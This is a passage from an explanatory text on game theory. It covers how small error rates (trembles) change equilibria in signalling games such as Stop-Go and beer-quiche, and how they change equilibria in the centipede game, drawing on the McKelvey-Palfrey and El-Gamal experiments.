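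Blume and colleagues study a survey technique that uses this cover deliberately. An interviewer who wants to know about drug use randomizes whether the respondent is asked "have you?" or "have you not?", and hears only the yes or no. A yes is then weak evidence about the respondent, which makes it less risky to answer honestly. In the laboratory, people with something to hide answered truthfully more often under this procedure, but the answers conveyed less information overall, whereas the theory had predicted at least as much information. In Stop-Go, the theory itself implies this kind of trade-off. Errors allow Player 1 to intend a fully revealing plan, but only where they make her action too weak as evidence to change Player 2's mind.

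The cover that errors provide can benefit both players. At π = 0.1, Player 1's average payoff without errors is 1.067 and Player 2's is 1.040. At ε = 0.1, still in the partial pooling region, these fall slightly to 1.063 and 1.038. At ε = 0.2, in the separating region, both are 1.108. After Go, one of the players wins a prize of 2 if Player 2 chooses Left, or 10/3 if he chooses Right, so their combined payoff is higher when he chooses Right. He does so half the time in the partial pooling region and 90 per cent of the time at ε = 0.2. Player 1 gains because she wins more often in state a, and Player 2 gains because many of her Go moves are accidents in state b, where Right wins him the larger prize.

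### Why lopsided priors need so few errors

The position of the sloping boundaries depends on how much evidence it takes to move Player 2's belief from π to his cutoff, k. Let R be how many times as likely Go must be in one state as in the other to move it that far. If π is below k, Go must be more likely in state a, and the indifference condition gives R = A(1 − π)/(2π). If π is above k, Go must be more likely in state b, and R is the reciprocal of that expression.

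With errors, Player 1 can make Go at most (2 − ε)/ε times likelier in one state than in the other. Her partial pooling plan fails when even this falls short of R, so both boundaries come from one formula:

threshold = 2/(1 + R).

At π = 0.5, R is only 5/3 and the threshold is 0.75. At π = 0.1, Go has to be 15 times as likely in state a as in state b, and the threshold is 2/16 = 0.125. At π = 0.9, Go has to be 5.4 times as likely in state b as in state a, and the threshold is 2/6.4, or about 0.31.

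As π approaches 0 or 1, R grows without limit and the threshold falls to 0. For example, if π = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and Player 1 intends to go only in state a, then about 100 of 10,000 games are in state a, and she goes in 99 of them. The other 9,900 are in state b, and she goes by accident in 99 of those. So when Player 2 sees her go, the two states are equally likely, even though she errs only once in a hundred moves.

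The threshold on the chart is roughly 1.2π for π near 0, but roughly 3.3(1 − π) for π near 1. Because k is 0.625, Player 2's belief has less far to fall from near certainty of a than it has to rise from near certainty of b. Weaker evidence is therefore enough when π is near 1, so the first move can remain revealing at a higher error rate.

The same boundaries appear if the error rate stays at 0.1 and the prior π varies instead. Player 2 chooses Left 5 per cent of the time when π is below 0.08, 50 per cent between 0.08 and 0.625, 70 per cent between 0.625 and 0.97, and 95 per cent above 0.97. Player 1's observed probability of going in state b rises gradually from 5 per cent at π = 0.08 to 95 per cent at 0.625. Her probability of going in state a then falls gradually from 95 per cent to 5 per cent as π rises to 0.97.

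Jeitschko and Normann (2009), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, found a simpler relation between noise and the prior in a game where the sender chooses a number instead of one of two actions. The sender wins a bonus if the receiver judges the sender to be the high type, and the two types have different favourite numbers. When the receiver sees the exact number, and implausible equilibria are ruled out, the types separate if the high type is the rarer one and pool otherwise. When random noise disturbs the number, the only equilibrium is separating, whatever the prior, and the prior affects only how far each type's choice is from its favourite. In Stop-Go, by contrast, errors can also produce pooling. Player 1 has only two actions, so she can't make a slightly different choice in each state, and in the pooling region Player 2's mistakes make the same action best in both.

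### Raising the prize

A is Player 1's prize in state a and Player 2's prize in state b, so changing it moves every boundary on the chart. The table compares three values of A, which are one just above 2, the 10/3 used so far, and 6, the top of the range that Balietti and colleagues considered.

| A | k | 2/A | Separating at π = 0.1 | at π = 0.5 | at π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 2 | 0.5 | 1 | ε above 0.2 | only near ε = 1 | 0.2 to nearly 1 |
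| 10/3 | 0.625 | 0.6 | above 0.125 | above 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.33 | above 0.07 | above 0.5 | never |

When A is just above 2, the chart is almost symmetrical. Partial pooling occupies a tent-shaped region that peaks at π = 0.5 and ε = 1, with separation on either side, and pooling has nearly disappeared.

A larger A gives Player 2 more reason to guess b, so he needs stronger evidence before he chooses Left. On the left of the chart, errors therefore make the evidence too weak sooner, and separation begins at a lower error rate. On the right, he starts out believing in a, and weaker evidence is now enough to make him switch to Right. Player 1 can provide that evidence even when she errs often, so her partial pooling plan continues to work at higher error rates and the floor of the separating wedge rises. The ceiling falls because a larger prize in state a makes it worth betting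 on a rarer mistake. The wedge therefore shrinks, and at A = 6 it starts only at π = 0.94. The pooling block becomes taller but narrower, since it needs π to be above k.

Within the partial pooling region, raising A changes how Player 1 plays in state b, even though it raises her prize only in state a. Suppose π is 0.5 and nobody errs. When A rises from 10/3 to 6, Player 1 still chooses Go every time in state a, but in state b, where her prize is still 2, her frequency of Go drops from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. The change also nearly doubles Player 2's prize in b, which gives him more to gain from choosing Right, so Go has to be a stronger sign of a to keep him indifferent. He still chooses Left half the time.

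### As errors become rare

For any fixed prior strictly between 0 and 1, the predictions converge smoothly to the equilibrium without errors as ε falls to zero. At π = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, Player 1 goes 99 per cent of the time in state a and 59.4 per cent in state b, compared with 100 and 60 per cent without errors. Ignoring the 2 per cent error rate here would make the predictions wrong by at most one percentage point.

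At an extreme prior, the same person could be badly wrong. With π = 0.01, the threshold for ε is about 0.012. Player 2 chooses Left half the time at every error rate below the threshold and less than 1 per cent of the time just above it. Any positive ε, however small, is above the threshold for some priors, so whether an error rate is small enough to ignore depends on how rare the rarer state is.

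In other signalling games, even a little noise can change the equilibria abruptly. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Noisy signaling*, studied a game in which chance disturbs the sender's message. When the prior is unfavourable to the sender, a separating equilibrium ceases to exist at low levels of noise, but one exists at intermediate and high levels. Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, used this sensitivity to select among equilibria in games that have a continuum of them. They kept only those that survive a small disturbance in what the receiver sees, which often leaves just one.

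Such a test has little use in Stop-Go, because the game normally has only one equilibrium. The exception is π = k, where Player 1 goes in both states and Player 2 can choose Left with any probability from 50 to 70 per cent. Small errors don't narrow this range because they affect Go equally in both states, so Player 2's belief stays at k and he remains indifferent.

Participants in the experiment by de Haan and colleagues separated even at low noise, where the theory has no separating equilibrium. A model in which people learn from experience and imitate each other accounted for their behaviour. People may therefore keep playing the same way at error rates where that is no longer an equilibrium, and the boundaries on the Stop-Go chart could be much less visible in behaviour than in the formulas.

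## What do mistakes do to moves that nobody would otherwise make?

In Stop-Go, Player 2 never has to interpret a move he was certain he wouldn't see, because in equilibrium Player 1 always goes in at least one of the states. Many other games do have such moves, such as arriving by van in the pooling equilibrium of the bicycle game. The buyer's refusal makes sense only if seeing a van would lower his belief that the bicycle is sound from 0.7 to 0.6 or less, but Bayes' rule allows any belief from 0 to 1 when the van had zero probability.

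The equilibrium therefore depends on a belief that nothing in the game would confirm or correct. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) points out that strategies have to be justified as best replies, but beliefs like this one may be largely arbitrary. If players can make any move by mistake, however, no move has probability zero, so Bayes' rule always gives a belief.

### Vanishing trembles

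Selten's 1975 theory asks which equilibria remain reasonable when players make very rare mistakes. Carbonell-Nicolau (2020), in *Perfect equilibria in games of incomplete information*, sets out a version for players with private information. A player who intends the strategy σ actually plays

(1 − α)σ + αμ,

where α is the chance of a tremble and μ gives the probability of each action when one occurs. This is the formula for observed probabilities again, with α in place of ε, except that μ can be any set of odds that leaves no action out. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if some sequence of equilibria of these perturbed games leads to it as α shrinks to zero.

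David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced a related concept, sequential equilibrium, in 1982. It specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Wherever players might have to move, they must choose a best reply given their beliefs there. Those beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that they are the limit of the beliefs Bayes' rule would give if everyone trembled, as the trembles shrink to zero. These trembles only fill in missing beliefs, whereas Selten's players must also guard against each other's mistakes. Rasmusen notes that every perfect equilibrium is sequential and that almost every sequential equilibrium is perfect.

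Consistency sometimes settles what a player must believe. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, the first of three players is supposed to end the game at once. If she doesn't, the second is supposed to choose T rather than B, and the third then moves without having seen that choice. Suppose the first player errs with probability ε₁ and the second with probability ε₂. If the third player has to move, the probability that the second chose T is

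ε₁(1 − ε₂) / (ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂) = 1 − ε₂,

which approaches 1 as the trembles vanish. One mistake is enough to explain why the third player is moving, so he shouldn't assume two.

In a game with one informed player, consistency may not restrict beliefs after a move that nobody would otherwise make. In the bicycle game, the buyer's belief about a seller who comes by van depends on how likely each kind of seller is to do so by mistake. The theorist can choose these two probabilities separately, so any belief is consistent with some pair of mistake probabilities that shrink to zero.

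### Beer and quiche

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published the standard example in 1987. It is the game of the bully and the stranger's breakfast, but now nine strangers in ten are strong. The stranger gains 1 from a favourite breakfast (beer if strong, quiche if weak) and 2 from avoiding a duel. The bully gains 1 if he duels a weak stranger or spares a strong one. The stranger's payoff is listed first.

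| Stranger | Breakfast | Bully duels | Bully spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong | quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak | beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak | quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Without errors, the game has two pooling outcomes. In one, every stranger orders beer and the bully would duel anyone who ordered quiche, so a weak stranger gets 2 from beer and would get only 1 from quiche. In the other, every stranger orders quiche and the bully would duel anyone who ordered beer, so a strong stranger gets 2 from quiche and would get only 1 from beer. Both are sequential equilibria, and both require the bully to believe that a stranger who orders the unexpected breakfast is at least as likely to be weak as strong.

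The second equilibrium seems odd because it treats ordering beer as a sign of weakness, although only strong strangers like beer. Vanishing trembles can still justify it. If weak strangers order beer by mistake t times as often as strong ones do, then after an accidental beer the probability that the stranger is weak is

0.1t / (0.1t + 0.9) = t / (t + 9).

This belief is 0.1 when t is 1, 0.5 when t is 9 and 0.9 when t is 81. Theorists can bring it as close to certainty as they like by giving weak strangers a tremble of ε and strong ones a tremble of ε². MIT OpenCourseWare uses this choice in a footnote to support the equilibrium in which everyone orders beer, but it works equally well for the one in which everyone orders quiche.

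Rasmusen objects to this freedom because the equilibrium depends on which trembles the theorist chooses, and it may be hard to say why one should be more common than another. In his example, a firm keeps rivals out of its market by believing that weak rivals would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. The belief doesn't violate Bayes' rule, but he sees no reason to hold it. *S Equilibrium* (2023) raises the same problem for perfect equilibrium, using a mixed equilibrium that is a best reply only to trembles that lie on one curve. Random trembles will almost certainly not lie on that curve.

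### Making every tremble equally likely

The uniform tremble removes this freedom. It comes from the theory of equilibrium selection that Harsanyi and Selten published in 1988. As Mitzkewitz (2017) explains in *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games*, they required every player to choose every action with at least the same small probability, solved this "uniformly perturbed" game, and then let this minimum probability shrink to zero.

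Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would recommend exactly one equilibrium in every finite game. Giving every move the same minimum probability suited that purpose, but it was not a finding about how people make mistakes. In *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and He (2017) still cite the lack of a clear foundation in individual behaviour as a drawback of these uniform trembles.

The solution below is a calculation from the payoffs in the table, with a fixed error rate ε for both players.

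Pooling on quiche fails as an equilibrium. If every stranger intends to order quiche, strangers order beer only by mistake, and strong and weak strangers make that mistake equally often. A stranger who orders beer is therefore still 90 per cent likely to be strong, so the bully intends to spare everyone. Strong strangers would then do better to order beer, which they prefer.

Exact pooling on beer fails for the same reason. After an accidental quiche, the bully is also 90 per cent sure that the stranger is strong, so he spares the stranger. Weak strangers would therefore do better to order quiche.

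What happens instead, when ε is below 0.2, is that strong strangers intend beer and weak strangers mix. A weak stranger is indifferent when the bully duels quiche-eaters exactly 50 percentage points more often than beer-drinkers, because the extra risk of losing 2 then cancels the gain of 1 from the better breakfast. The bully duels beer-drinkers only by mistake, with probability ε/2, so he must duel quiche-eaters with observed probability (1 + ε)/2. He is willing to mix only if a quiche-eater is equally likely to be weak or strong:

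0.1 × (observed probability that a weak stranger orders quiche) = 0.9 × ε/2.

Weak strangers therefore order quiche with observed probability 4.5ε. At ε = 0.1, out of 1,000 strangers, 45 of the 900 strong ones order quiche, all by accident. Of the 100 weak ones, 45 also order it, 5 by accident and 40 on purpose.

| ε | Weak order quiche: intended, observed | Strong order quiche, observed | Duel after quiche: intended, observed |
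|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.0%, 4.5% | 0.5% | 50.5%, 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 21.1%, 22.5% | 2.5% | 52.6%, 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 44.4%, 45% | 5% | 55.6%, 55% |
| 0.19 | 93.8%, 85.5% | 9.5% | 61.7%, 59.5% |
| 0.3 | 100%, 85% | 15% | 0%, 15% |

At ε = 0.2 weak strangers always intend to order quiche, so they can't order it any more often. Above that rate the types separate, each intending to order its favourite breakfast, and the bully intends to spare everyone. Seeing quiche still makes him think the stranger is more likely to be weak than he did before, but strong strangers order it by accident so often that most quiche-eaters are strong. Accidents provide the same cover in the separating regions of Stop-Go.

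The equilibrium is unique at every error rate between 0 and 1 except 0.2, where the bully can duel quiche-eaters with any observed probability from 10 to 60 per cent. Just below that rate he duels them about 60 per cent of the time, and just above it about 10 per cent.

Ignoring errors makes predictions much less accurate here than in Stop-Go at even odds. Weak strangers never order quiche in the equilibrium where both types pool on beer, but with an error rate of only 0.1 they order it 45 per cent of the time. Strong strangers are so common that their few mistaken orders make quiche fairly safe, so weak strangers order it more often, until the bully again has reason to duel someone who orders it.

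### What is left when the trembles vanish

As ε falls to zero, so does 4.5ε, and the outcome approaches pooling on beer, even though exact pooling on beer fails at every positive error rate. Both are true because deliberate quiche orders become rare at the same rate as accidental ones. However small ε is, eight of every nine quiche orders from weak strangers are deliberate, and the bully's belief after quiche stays at one half.

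Assuming instead that an unexpected move leaves the prior unchanged would give a different result. Rasmusen calls this assumption passive conjectures and describes the usual argument for it, that the move was a mistake and all types are equally likely to make mistakes. In beer-quiche, the bully would still believe the stranger is strong with 90 per cent probability after any unexpected breakfast. Both pooling equilibria would then fail, leaving no equilibrium, because the game without errors has no other kind. The uniform tremble also makes mistakes equally likely for all types, but it lets weak strangers respond to how the bully interprets an unexpected breakfast.

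Cho and Kreps rejected pooling on quiche by an argument that doesn't depend on error rates. A weak stranger who gets quiche and no duel already has 3, and beer could bring at most 2. The bully should therefore conclude that anyone who orders beer is strong. This is their intuitive criterion, which rules out beliefs that attribute a move to a type that couldn't gain from it. When applied to pooling on beer, the criterion makes the bully certain that a quiche-eater is weak, so he always duels. Under the uniform tremble, he thinks there is an even chance that a quiche-eater is weak, and he duels about half the time when errors are very rare. Both approaches predict pooling on beer, but they differ on how often the bully duels a quiche-eater. An experiment could measure this difference if a few participants ordered quiche.

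### When weak types err more often

Now suppose that weak and strong strangers have different error rates and that everyone intends to order quiche. If the weak strangers' error rate is at least nine times the strong strangers' rate, at least half of accidental beers come from weak strangers. With rates of 10 per cent and 1 per cent, for example, 10,000 strangers include 9,000 strong ones, who order 45 accidental beers, and 1,000 weak ones, who order 50. The bully then does best to duel beer-drinkers. As long as his own error rate is no more than one half, he can duel them often enough to make strong strangers stay with quiche, so pooling on quiche is an equilibrium despite the errors.

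The error rates therefore don't have to be equal. Pooling on quiche is excluded whenever the weak type's error rate is less than nine times the strong type's. That critical ratio is the odds that a stranger is strong, so if only 60 per cent were strong, it would be 1.5. Error rates of 15 per cent for the weak and 10 per cent for the strong would then be enough to bring pooling on quiche back, and two groups of people could plausibly differ by that much.

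Theorists have tried to derive the ratio instead of assuming it. Myerson proposed that players should make a mistake much less often when it loses them more, but this doesn't settle the ratio, because the size of the loss depends on when one measures it. In the quiche equilibrium, a strong stranger who orders beer loses 1 and a weak one loses 3, which suggests that the strong type should err more. But suppose the stranger chooses a complete plan before learning his type. A mistake in the weak type's instruction then loses him 3 only one time in ten, or 0.3 on average, while a mistake in the strong type's instruction loses him 0.9 on average. By this measure the weak type should err more, which supports pooling on quiche. Fudenberg and He report that Cho and Kreps had already noticed that measuring losses this way makes rare types tremble more. They therefore compare mistakes only after players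 know their types.

Fudenberg and He interpret trembles as deliberate experiments by players who are still learning how others behave. If the bully's behaviour made beer at least as good as quiche for a weak stranger, a strong one would strictly prefer beer. Strong strangers have more reason to try beer, so Fudenberg and He require them to tremble towards it at least as often as weak ones. This requirement rules out equilibria in which both types choose quiche. The argument is convincing for people who are exploring the game, but it gives little reason to expect the same pattern when participants press the wrong key by accident.

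Economists also still assume unequal trembles. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) studies sales in which the seller knows more than the buyer about quality. In its introductory examples, the buyer takes any price that sellers never ask in equilibrium as a sign of low quality. To justify this, the paper assumes that trembles by sellers with good news become negligible compared with trembles by sellers with bad news. If both kinds of seller trembled equally often towards the same prices, the buyer could learn nothing about quality from a price asked only by mistake.

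### Asking for more than one set of trembles

The definitions don't specify which trembles to use. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, note that Kreps and Wilson gave no explicit guidance on constructing the sequence, and that Kreps thought "a lot of bodies are buried" in the definition of consistency. Their own method constructs suitable sequences systematically, so a computer can find a sequential equilibrium, but it doesn't identify which sequences resemble real mistakes. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* leaves the same choice open, because its definition coincides with Selten's when the number of actions is finite.

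Milchtaich proposes agnostic sequential equilibrium, in which each player's strategy has to be a best reply under every consistent belief instead of just one. To show how much a single belief can affect the outcome, he describes a dollar that is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow one. One player knows which and offers to sell the information, and the other may open one box. Without the information, a guess is worth 50 cents. If one consistent belief is enough, any price from 0 to 50 cents can be an equilibrium price, because the buyer can refuse every other price, believing that a seller who asks it knows the dollar is in the blue box. Under a broader form of Milchtaich's concept, which allows some responses to be left unspecified, the seller's only possible equilibrium payoff is 50 cents.

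A test this strict can rule out every equilibrium. In the beer-quiche game, neither pooling equilibrium passes, because each needs the bully to duel after an unexpected breakfast, and dueling is the wrong choice if the stranger is strong. Pooling on beer passes only if we add Cho and Kreps's restriction on beliefs. Milchtaich shows that some games have no agnostic equilibrium.

Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, uses a less demanding version of the idea. An outcome must survive every sufficiently small disturbance of behaviour, but the theorist may adjust payoffs slightly so that it does. Such outcomes exist in every finite game, and in signalling games they pass the standard tests, including the intuitive criterion. In the beer-quiche game, the only such outcome is pooling on beer. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, start from general principles,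 such as that adding irrelevant strategies or players should not change the solution. An older notion of stability, also defined through trembles, satisfies these principles.

Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, add independent random shocks to the players' payoffs instead of trembles. They use these shocks to determine what a player should infer from a move that had no chance of happening.

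The calculation with unequal error rates shows why pooling on beer is much more robust than pooling on quiche. If weak strangers order quiche by mistake less than nine times as often as strong ones do, they can also order it on purpose, often enough to make the bully willing to duel anyone who orders it. Above that ratio, their mistakes alone make him willing. Under pooling on quiche, the bully must instead be willing to duel anyone who orders beer. If weak strangers order beer by mistake too rarely for that, some would have to order it on purpose, and they have no reason to, because quiche is both their favourite and the safer choice.

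For the same reason, the weak strangers' error rate often doesn't affect what an observer sees. If strong strangers err at a rate of 10 per cent, weak ones order quiche 45 per cent of the time whether their own rate is 10 per cent or 30 per cent. Accidents account for 5 of those 45 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second.

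## How do small error rates affect games with several moves?

In Stop-Go and the beer-quiche game, each player moves at most once. In a longer game, players also have to allow for future mistakes, and the chance of a slip at the last move can affect the best choice at the first. Economists often study this in the centipede game. Two players take turns either taking the larger share of a sum of money, which ends the game, or passing, which usually increases the sum. El-Gamal and colleagues used a version with three moves and called the players Red and Blue.

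| Move | What happens | Red gets | Blue gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red takes | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Blue takes | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Red takes | $16 | $4 |
| 3 | Red passes | $8 | $32 |

### Working back from the last move

Backward induction solves a game like this from the end. At move three, Red can take $16 or pass and get $8, so she takes. Blue can foresee this at move two, where passing would leave him with $4, so he takes $8. Red can foresee that at move one, where passing would leave her with $2, so she takes $4. The game therefore ends at move one, even though both players would be better off if they reached move three.

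Now suppose that both players choose at random with probability ε at every move. The results from here to the end of the discussion of imitation are calculations from the payoffs, not experimental findings. Red still intends to take at move three, but she passes by accident with probability ε/2, and Blue then gets $32. If he passes at move two, his expected payoff is

4(1 − ε/2) + 32(ε/2) = 4 + 14ε.

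If ε is above 2/7, or about 0.29, this is more than the $8 he could take. By passing, he risks $4 to gain $24, which pays off on average if Red passes more than one time in seven.

Red has to consider her own future mistakes as well as Blue's. Because she might pass by accident at move three, reaching that move is worth only 16 − 4ε dollars to her. If Blue intends to take at move two, passing at move one is worth 2 + 7ε − 2ε² dollars to Red. Until ε reaches about 0.31, this is less than the $4 she gets by taking. Both players therefore intend to take at every move when ε is below 2/7, just as they would without errors. At 2/7, Blue switches to passing. This raises the value to Red of passing at move one from $3.84 to $13.02, so she switches to passing at that move too.

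Players intend to take at every move if the error rate ε is below 2/7, and to pass until the last move if it is above 2/7. The game therefore reaches move three 2 per cent of the time at ε = 0.28 but 73 per cent of the time at ε = 0.29. Adding more moves doesn't change the threshold, as long as the piles keep doubling and the larger one stays four times the smaller.

An error rate of 0.1 is well below the threshold, so by itself it doesn't change what any player intends to do. It has a larger effect if some players pass on purpose.

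### Players who always pass

El-Gamal and colleagues assumed that some people are altruists, meaning players who intend to pass at every opportunity. Altruists make mistakes too, so they take by accident with probability ε/2. If Blue believes at move two that Red is an altruist with probability s, he expects a final pass with probability

s(1 − ε/2) + (1 − s)ε/2 = ε/2 + s(1 − ε).

Blue should pass if the chance that Red will pass on the final move is above 1/7. Without errors, the share of altruists, s, has to be above 14.3 per cent. With an error rate, ε, of 0.1, accidents alone produce a final pass 5 per cent of the time, so s only has to be above 10.3 per cent. With ε = 0.2, s only has to be above 5.4 per cent. Errors can therefore substitute for altruists, because Blue gets the same $32 whether Red passes out of kindness or by accident.

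### Why selfish players imitate altruists

Blue's belief about Red at move two depends on Red's first move. If selfish Reds always took at move one and nobody made mistakes, only altruists would pass there. Blue would then be sure that a Red who passed was an altruist, so he would pass too. But then a selfish Red could also pass at move one and take $16 at move three. She would risk $2 to gain $12, which is worthwhile if Blue passes more than one time in seven.

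Suppose one player in five is an altruist, everyone knows it, and nobody makes mistakes. All Reds pass at move one, so at move two Blue still believes there is a 20 per cent chance that Red is an altruist. Passing gives Blue an expected 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 4 = $9.60, which is more than $8. A selfish Red ends up with $16 instead of $4.

If only 5 per cent of players are altruists, selfish Reds can't all keep passing. A selfish Blue would see only a 5 per cent chance that Red was an altruist and would take, so Red would do better to take first. In equilibrium, selfish Reds pass just often enough that Blue, after seeing a pass, believes Red is an altruist with probability 1/7. This requires six selfish imitators for every altruist, so 35 per cent of Reds pass at the first move. Selfish Blues pass about 10 per cent of the time, so one Blue in seven passes, counting the altruists. A Red who imitates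 an altruist earns $4 on average, the same as she would by taking, because any extra profit would attract more imitators and make Blue more suspicious.

Errors make imitation more common here.

| ε | Altruist share Blue must believe in at move two | Reds who pass at move one, if 5% are altruists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 12.4% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 10.3% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 84% |

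When one player in twenty is an altruist, the error rate above which every selfish player intends to pass until move three falls from 0.29 to about 0.21. Behaviour also changes a good deal as the error rate rises towards that threshold.

When altruists are very rare, errors have the opposite effect. Suppose ε = 0.1 and only one player in 200 is an altruist. If no selfish Reds imitated altruists, over 90 per cent of the Reds who passed at move one would be selfish players who had made a mistake. A pass is then such weak evidence of altruism that Blue takes, so selfish Reds have no reason to imitate altruists. Without errors, about 3 per cent of selfish Reds would imitate them.

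### The 1992 experiment

The idea that a few altruists could keep a centipede game going came from an experiment in which people rarely took the money at the first move (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992, *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*). *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the sessions. The 138 participants, students at Caltech and Pasadena City College, played on networked computers and received their winnings in cash. Each kept the same colour throughout a session and met every player of the other colour exactly once, so nobody could use what they had learned about an opponent in a later game against them.

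In the four-move game, Red could take 40 cents at the start and leave Blue 10. Both piles doubled after each pass, so at the last move Blue could take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60. A six-move game continued in the same way. The table shows how many games reached each move and how often the player then took the money. Its figures come from McKelvey and Palfrey (2015), *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*.

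| Move | Four-move game: reached | took | Six-move game: reached | took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 7% | 281 | 1% |
| 2 | 261 | 38% | 279 | 6% |
| 3 | 161 | 65% | 261 | 21% |
| 4 | 57 | 75% | 205 | 53% |
| 5 | – | – | 97 | 73% |
| 6 | – | – | 26 | 85% |

For the six-move game, the erratum repeats the fourth-move rate for the fifth move, but its counts give a fifth-move rate of 73 per cent. Higher stakes made people somewhat quicker to take. When the payoffs in the four-move game were quadrupled, 15 per cent took at the first move, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*.

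In the experiment, the rate of taking rose steadily from move to move. A fixed error rate can't produce this pattern on its own. An error rate below 2/7 predicts that players take at least 86 per cent of the time at every move. An error rate above 2/7 predicts that players have the same low probability of taking at every move before the last.

Passing early was reasonable, given what the other players did. Based on the counts in the four-move game, Reds who passed at the first move earned about $1.19 on average, instead of the 40 cents they could have taken. Blues who passed at the second earned about $1.25 instead of 80 cents. Passing lost money on average only at the last move.

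McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results with a model in which each player thinks the other might be an altruist. Selfish players then randomize between taking and passing in the early moves, and become more likely to take as the pile grows. *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2010) reports that the estimated share of altruists was about 5 per cent. This is close to the share observed directly, since nine of the 138 participants consistently passed and only one took at every opportunity, according to *Engineering & Science*.

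The model also allowed players to choose the wrong action or to be wrong about how common altruists were. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that both kinds of error were statistically significant. Altruists alone could not explain all the passing at move four, the last move. If 5 per cent of Blues always passed, then by a rough calculation they would make up about 8 per cent of the Blues who reached that move, but 25 per cent of players there gave up $1.60 by passing.

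McKelvey and Palfrey allowed the chance of an error to fall as players gained experience. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, later looked for this effect in the 281 four-move games. They numbered the outcomes from 1, when Red takes at once, to 5, when everyone passes, and found that the outcome fell by 0.067 per game played, or about 0.6 of a move over a ten-game session. To check whether this was chance, they shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times while keeping each pair's result fixed, and no shuffled order produced as steep a fall. A model in which players' errors changed with experience also fitted the data better than earlier models without that change.

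Even if people hadn't become more accurate, games would end sooner if participants learned that altruists were rarer than they had thought, or if those who had lost money by passing became more cautious. Westveld and Hoff also found that games with a player in common had similar outcomes, so a single error rate for everyone leaves out some lasting differences between people.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) notes that experimenters have replicated the basic result extensively, in games of different lengths. In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, participants who played under the exact 1992 design moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster than the original participants had.

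The explanation that combines altruists with errors is less secure. Kawagoe and Takizawa fitted players' first games with a model that has no altruists, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason and each assumes that the others reason less far. This model predicted those games better than one with both altruists and errors. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* also found a good deal of passing in games where the total payoff never grows and altruism gives no reason to pass.

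In both explanations, people pass because of what they expect from the other player. Chess players are a useful comparison because they may expect each other to think ahead. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players took the money at the first move, and that every Grandmaster did. They also had chess players and students play each other, and Kawagoe and Takizawa report that participants came closer to backward induction when their opponents were better at it. Kawagoe and Takizawa doubt, however, that skill at chess is a good measure of skill at backward induction.

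### What can players learn from one opponent?

In a study published in 1993, El-Gamal and colleagues examined how players' expectations change by testing whether they use their experience with one opponent to judge the next. Seventy-six Caltech undergraduates played the three-move game in 19 groups of four, called matches, each with two Reds and two Blues. Every student played two games, one against each player of the other colour, and saw only the results of their own games. El-Gamal and colleagues focused on the first few rounds because they believed most of the learning happens then. Experimenters often discard these rounds because behaviour is still unsettled.

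The model has three unknown numbers. The first is the true share of altruists. The second is the error rate, with errors taking the form of a coin flip that all the students know about. The third describes how optimistic the students are. Each student thinks the altruist share is equally likely to be any value between zero and a personal upper limit, and assumes that everyone else has the same limit. The limits actually differ, and the third number is the highest one in the population.

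El-Gamal and colleagues compared two versions of this model. In the non-sequential version, students don't use the first game to revise their opinion about altruists in general, so they play the second game just as they played the first. In the sequential version, they do revise it, using Bayes' rule, so a student might pass in the first game partly to learn more.

Errors reduce how much a player can learn from one game. Take a student whose upper limit is 25 per cent, and who therefore expects 12.5 per cent of players to be altruists. Knowing for certain that her first opponent was an altruist would raise her estimate to 16.7 per cent, while knowing that he was selfish would lower it only to 11.9 per cent, since she already expected most people to be selfish. If her only evidence is a single final pass and the error rate is 0.15, her estimate rises to only 14.9 per cent, because a selfish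 player might have passed by accident.

### Finding the equilibrium by computer

In the sequential version, a selfish student's plan consists of ten probabilities of passing. Two are for the first game, one for a Red at move one and one for a Blue at move two. The other eight are for the second game, two for each of the four ways the first could have ended. Move three needs no probability because a selfish Red always intends to take there. The non-sequential version has only two probabilities because the plan is the same for both games.

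El-Gamal and colleagues looked for a plan that would be a best reply if every other selfish player used it. They added an imaginary coin toss at the start to decide who is Red, so that one plan could cover both colours.

They then scored each candidate plan. For each of the 1,024 plans that involve no mixing, one for every combination of ten definite choices, their program calculated how much a player would gain by switching to it while everyone else kept to the candidate. It squared the gains and added them up, counting a loss as zero. A switch that gained 50 cents would add 0.25 to the score. Switches to mixed plans need no separate check, because a mixed plan pays an average of what the unmixed ones pay. The score is zero only when no switch is profitable, so any plan with a score of zero is an equilibrium.

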